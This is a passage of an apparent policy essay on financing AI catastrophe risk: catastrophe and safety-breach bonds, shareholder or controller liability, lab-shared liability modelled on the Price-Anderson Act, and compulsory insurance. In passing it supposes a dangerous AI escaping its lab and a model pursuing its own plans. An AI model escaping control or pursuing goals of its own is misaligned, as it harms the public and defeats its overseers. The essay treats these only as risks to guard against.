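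AI Frontiers expects the bonds to make the worst outcomes less likely too, because safer practices reduce every kind of risk. That is plausible for good security and careful monitoring, but less so for a danger that appears only in models far more capable than any that have caused an accident.

As of December 2026, no AI catastrophe bond is publicly known to have been sold. AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought one at a reasonable price, that would suggest the risk is higher than labs assume. A lack of buyers could also mean that investors dislike a risk they can't model, especially one likely to cause losses when their technology shares are falling.

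### Bonds that convert after a safety breach

A catastrophe bond pays out after people have been hurt. A lab could instead sell a bond that converts to shares or is written off when the lab breaks a safety rule, as some bank bonds do when a bank runs short of capital. The trigger might be a finding by outside evaluators that the lab had trained or released a model in breach of its own published policy. Such a bond could work even for extinction risk, because the penalty would come while courts and markets still exist.

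Canceling the debt after a breach would be a mistake because the owners would gain from breaking the rule. If a lab owed $20 billion and the evaluators found a breach, its shareholders would be $20 billion richer. If the bond instead converted into shares at half the market price, the bondholders of a lab worth $1.5 trillion would get shares worth about $39.5 billion for the $20 billion owed to them, and the other owners would lose about $19.5 billion. Once the interest rate was fixed, cutting the yearly chance of a breach from 2 to 1 percent would save the owners an average of $195 million a year, almost 20 times the saving on the catastrophe bond.

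The conversion price also determines the bondholders' incentives. If they lose their money after a breach, they have reason to check the lab carefully before they buy and to keep quiet about any breach afterward. If they profit from a breach, they would look for one, and might report things the lab would have hidden but might also sue over trivial lapses.

Defining the trigger is again the hard part. If a breach means breaking the lab's current policy, the lab can loosen the policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause. The contract could use the policy as it stood on the day of the sale, but a safety policy may be out of date in a year. Evaluators would also face enormous pressure if one paragraph in a report could shift $20 billion from one party to another, and the loser would probably go to court.

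Companies have already sold bonds whose terms depend on their conduct. The Italian utility Enel had to pay an extra quarter of a percentage point in interest on several bonds after it missed an emissions target for 2023. The penalty was mild, and it was tied to a figure the company calculates every year. No AI lab is known to have issued a bond with a safety trigger.

### Making shareholders pay beyond their stake

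Limited liability is a rule that legislatures created and could change. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) proposed that shareholders should owe whatever damages their company can't pay, in proportion to the shares they own. Ordinary lenders could not collect from shareholders this way, because they can protect themselves by charging more interest.

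Their example is a hotel company in which a wealthy investor owns 5 percent and two hoteliers with little money own the rest. A fire causes damages that exceed the company's assets by $200 million. Partners in an ordinary partnership can each be liable for the whole debt, so the wealthy investor might have to pay all $200 million. Under the proportional rule, the investor would owe $10 million. Victims would recover less, but investors could buy shares without worrying about how rich the other shareholders were.

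For an AI lab the sums could be much larger. Suppose Anthropic, worth $1.5 trillion at its offer price, caused a disaster that cost about $16 trillion, as much as the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States, and victims recovered $500 billion from the company. Shareholders would owe the other $15.5 trillion. Someone with $10,000 of shares would owe about $103,000, and Amazon, which owns 14.6 percent, would owe almost $2.3 trillion. A $100 billion index fund with 3 percent of its money in Anthropic would owe $31 billion, so savers who never chose to invest in AI could lose almost a third of their money.

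The rule would also affect the share price long before any disaster. Suppose the disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, and investors want a 12 percent return and expect 3 percent growth. Under limited liability, the danger lowers Anthropic's value by about 1 percent. If courts could collect the full cost from shareholders, they would also expect to pay an average of $15.5 billion a year, and the shares would fall by about 11 percent. Investors would then have a strong reason to find out which labs were more dangerous, and managers would see those findings reflected in their share price.

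Shareholders who expected a company to face large claims would try to sell their shares to avoid liability. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore determine who is liable when victims sue, when managers learn that lawsuits are very likely, or when the company dissolves, whichever comes first. A lab's managers might learn days before the public that a dangerous AI had escaped, and anyone who sold shares in those days would still have to pay.

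The law professor Joseph Grundfest objected that the shares would end up with investors who can't be made to pay. Funds in countries that ignore American judgments could outbid everyone else for shares in dangerous companies. Companies could also raise money through convertible bonds or other securities that behave like shares but aren't legally shares.

Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, argued that courts could treat other securities as shares whenever a company used them to escape liability. They point out that American courts once handled similar tricks by bank shareholders without much trouble. They admit that foreign owners are the hardest case. For risky industries, they suggest requiring perhaps 60 percent of shareholders to be people or institutions that an American court can reach, and exempting companies that buy a great deal of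 insurance.

That solution would be hard to apply to frontier labs, because sovereign funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore have bought large stakes in them, as has Japan's SoftBank. A 60 percent rule might work at Anthropic, where Amazon and Google hold so much of the stock, but it would limit how much any American lab could raise abroad. Labs in other countries could still sell shares with limited liability.

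LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* proposes making whoever controls a company liable, instead of all its shareholders. Victims could usually bring a single lawsuit rather than thousands, and whoever was in control when the wrongful act happened would be liable even if the harm came later. The liability would fall on those who decide how fast the company moves. The rule would have real force at Google DeepMind, whose controller is one of the richest companies in the world. At Anthropic, the controllers are seven founders, who could pay only a small fraction of very large damages and may already have most of their wealth in the company. At OpenAI, the liable controller might be a charity.

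No legislature is known to have adopted either rule for AI companies. Hansmann and Kraakman conceded that their rule would be hard to get through Congress.

### What happened when owners were liable

American bank shareholders once faced double liability, which meant that if their bank failed, they could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* reports that fewer than 10 states required this in 1851, but the federal government and 34 states did by 1930. Colorado had triple liability, and California set no limit. Most of these rules disappeared during the 1930s and soon after, once federal deposit insurance protected depositors instead.

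*Shareholder liability and bank failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared around 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighboring states during the Great Depression. Banks whose shareholders had limited liability were 29 percent more likely to get into distress than banks whose shareholders were liable for more. This is good evidence that owners with more to lose run safer companies, since the banks faced much the same economy on either side of a state border.

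Economists who compared banks in New York and New Jersey, however, found no evidence that double liability had reduced risk before the Depression, although depositors at double-liability banks were less likely to run once it came. They think depositors who felt protected by the shareholders' extra liability stopped watching the bank, which canceled out the owners' greater caution. This effect matters less for an AI catastrophe because most of the victims would be strangers who weren't watching the lab anyway.

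Parent companies provide a more recent test, which is also closer to the problem of harm to outsiders. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent company generally doesn't have to pay for a bankrupt subsidiary's pollution unless the parent itself ran the polluting plant. Until then, courts in some parts of the country had held parents liable merely because they controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. The ruling therefore reduced liability in those regions and changed little elsewhere.

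*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) used this difference to study plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies. It compared plants with the same parent, and plants using the same chemicals, on either side of the legal divide. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than the others and cut their investment in cleaner production by 15 to 17 percent. Their output and employment didn't change, so the extra pollution came from the plants taking less care.

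The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances. The judgment-proof theory predicts this, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. The increase was also larger where executives' pay rose more with share-price volatility. Shares in the parents most exposed to the case gained about 1 percent around the Supreme Court hearing, which suggests that investors understood the value of the protection.

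This is the best evidence that making owners pay would change a company's conduct before a disaster. But a parent company can give its subsidiary orders, whereas someone with a few hundred shares in Anthropic can't. So the finding applies most directly to labs with a single powerful owner, such as xAI inside SpaceX and DeepMind inside Alphabet. And cleaning up a toxic site costs $43 million on average, which most large parents can pay.

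Companies also rearrange themselves to avoid liability. Hansmann and Kraakman cite a study which found that small firms formed unusually fast in hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980, and which attributed this to companies trying to escape damages. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Shell announced that it would hire independent shippers to carry crude oil. An AI lab could similarly put its riskiest training runs in a separate company that rented its computers and owned nothing. Making shareholders or controllers liable is supposed to prevent this, but only if every important country enforces it.

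Skeptics of making investors bear the cost doubt that limited liability leaves many victims unpaid, since companies rarely go bankrupt over damages. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that victims often settle for whatever the company can pay, so the shortfall never shows up in bankruptcy court. They also cite asbestos claims against the manufacturer Johns-Manville. A trust fund with $1.7 billion, most of the company's value, ran out after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims.

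### When the other labs pay

Friedman proposes that if a lab caused a catastrophe and couldn't cover the damages, all the other frontier labs would have to pay the remainder. Each lab's share would depend on how risky it was, as estimated by a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. American insurers already have a similar arrangement, in which state funds collect money from healthy insurers to pay the customers of a failed one.

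In the example with five labs worth 200 each, the lab that goes fast still prefers to be careful only if the chance of disaster is above 15 percent, because it loses no more than before. But its rivals now have a stake in what it does. At a 5 percent chance of disaster, going fast gains the lab 20 on average and costs the other four 10 each, 40 in total. They could pay it 30 to be careful, and everyone would be better off. Friedman hopes the labs would use cheaper methods, such as sharing safety tools and agreeing to outside audits. He would give them an explicit exemption from competition law.

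A lab could become more reckless if others must pay for its mistakes. Friedman answers that the others would pay only once the lab had exhausted its own money, so its owners would still lose everything first. The remaining recklessness is the kind that exists already, but well-informed rivals would bear its cost instead of the public.

The bigger difficulty may be the size of the bill. At $16 trillion, it would bankrupt all five labs, including the careful ones, so a lab's own caution would do little to protect it from another lab's recklessness. The formula would also charge labs mainly for being large. A lab that doubled its safety testing while using the same computers would owe as much as before, unless the formula also counted testing. The rule would apply only if a court first found some lab liable.

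The American nuclear industry has operated under a limited version of this for half a century. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the industry's liability for an accident to the insurance available to it. Each nuclear site buys about $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country owes a retrospective premium of up to about $158 million per reactor, paid in yearly installments of about $25 million. The two layers total roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any harm beyond that.

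Nuclear operators do monitor one another. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams inspect and grade member plants. But they did so only after the accident at Three Mile Island, although Congress had added the retrospective premiums in 1975. Fear that another accident would close the whole industry probably motivated them more than the premiums, which were then only $5 million per reactor. AI labs might need a similar scare before they monitored one another.

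Critics of the Act usually object to its cap on liability. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, so the cap would protect American operators from most of the cost of a disaster that size. In return for the cap, victims get money quickly, though Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that it does not limit the harm itself. They suggest a similar limit for AI labs as a reward for certified safety practices. That could be a good bargain if certification were rigorous, but under a weak standard a lab could be reckless and still have its liability capped.

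Nuclear operators also remain liable for harm done by third parties if their own security was inadequate. Under the same rule, an AI lab with inadequate security would be liable if someone stole its model and used it to make a weapon, which might otherwise count as the thief's fault alone.

Congress renewed Price-Anderson in 2024. No government is known to have passed an equivalent for frontier AI, or Friedman's broader version.

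### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance can make a company careless, because someone else pays for its accidents. Insurers respond by inspecting their customers, charging risky ones more and refusing to cover those who ignore basic precautions. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asks when these measures outweigh the carelessness.

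Whether insurance makes a company safer depends first on how careful the company would have been without it. Insurance helps little where customers would leave after an accident, and most with rare disasters that hurt strangers. Studies of pollution insurance seem to fit this pattern. Insurance for small, frequent leaks sometimes led companies to pollute more, while insurance for large spills and leaking storage tanks made accidents less common.

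Insurers also have to make the effort to reduce risk. Trout finds that they try hardest when they have a lot of money at stake in a single policy, specialize in one industry and don't have to worry about competitors copying their safety work. American Nuclear Insurers, which has nuclear engineers on its staff, inspects power plants and adjusts their premiums based on what it finds. Mutuals, which are insurers owned jointly by the companies they insure, tend to do even better because the owners share the savings from fewer accidents and are harder to fool.

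Trout builds on this to propose that a few of the most advanced AI developers be required to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against specific catastrophes, including biological weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure. They couldn't use a captive, an insurance company that a firm sets up to insure only itself, because it would have no more reason for caution than its parent. The labs could form a mutual insurer. If they didn't, the government would force ordinary insurers to provide the insurance together, at a higher price.

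Trout contrasts this with requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of general AI cover. Insurers would compete for that business, exclude catastrophes from their policies and wait to see what claims came in.

Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover might cost 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, a little more than Anthropic earns in a day. A discount on that premium wouldn't persuade a lab to delay a model, so any real effect would have to come from the insurer's conditions and inspections. If cover were compulsory and insurers could withdraw it, they could tell a lab to fix its security or stop operating. No shareholder, lender or strategic partner is known to have used that power.

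Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers can tell safe labs from dangerous ones, since insurers have struggled to judge their customers' computer security. Trout concedes much of the point but says insurers can still require precautions that obviously help, as they did when they made customers use a second login step. They can also charge more to labs that operate at a larger scale, which would at least discourage reckless growth.

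Insurers have a mixed record with rare disasters. They have priced nuclear accidents well enough to stay profitable, and life insurers came through the coronavirus fairly well because they had planned for pandemics. But the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the business closures of 2020 caught insurers unprepared and caused ruinous losses. Trout concludes that insurers cope only with dangers they have thought about. Some AI dangers, such as a stolen model, are easy to imagine, but a model pursuing its own plans is much harder to describe in a policy.

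Insurers can also offer only limited coverage, and Trout puts the most that one company can buy at about $20 billion. When he looked at the labs' finances in 2025, a $20 billion bill might have bankrupted Anthropic, but after its listing the company had roughly $250 billion in cash. Insurance could now cover only harm that the richest labs could pay for themselves, and the public would still bear any harm beyond what the labs can pay for. The inspections might still be worth having, particularly if the same precautions prevent both kinds of harm.

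Existing policies offer little cover in the meantime. They almost always exclude warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays for any single event. In late 2025 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. These may remove cover that ordinary businesses using the models thought they had. A lack of insurance could make the labs either safer or less safe. A rich lab without it has to pay for its own small accidents, which gives it a reason to prevent them.

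California's and New York's frontier AI laws cover safety frameworks and incident reports but don't require catastrophe insurance, and no other government is known to require it. If insurers wouldn't provide the required cover, the requirement would amount to a ban, which Trout calls a "pyrrhic victory". People who want the most advanced training paused might disagree, because a lab that nobody will insure at any price is close to the kind of lab they think should stop.
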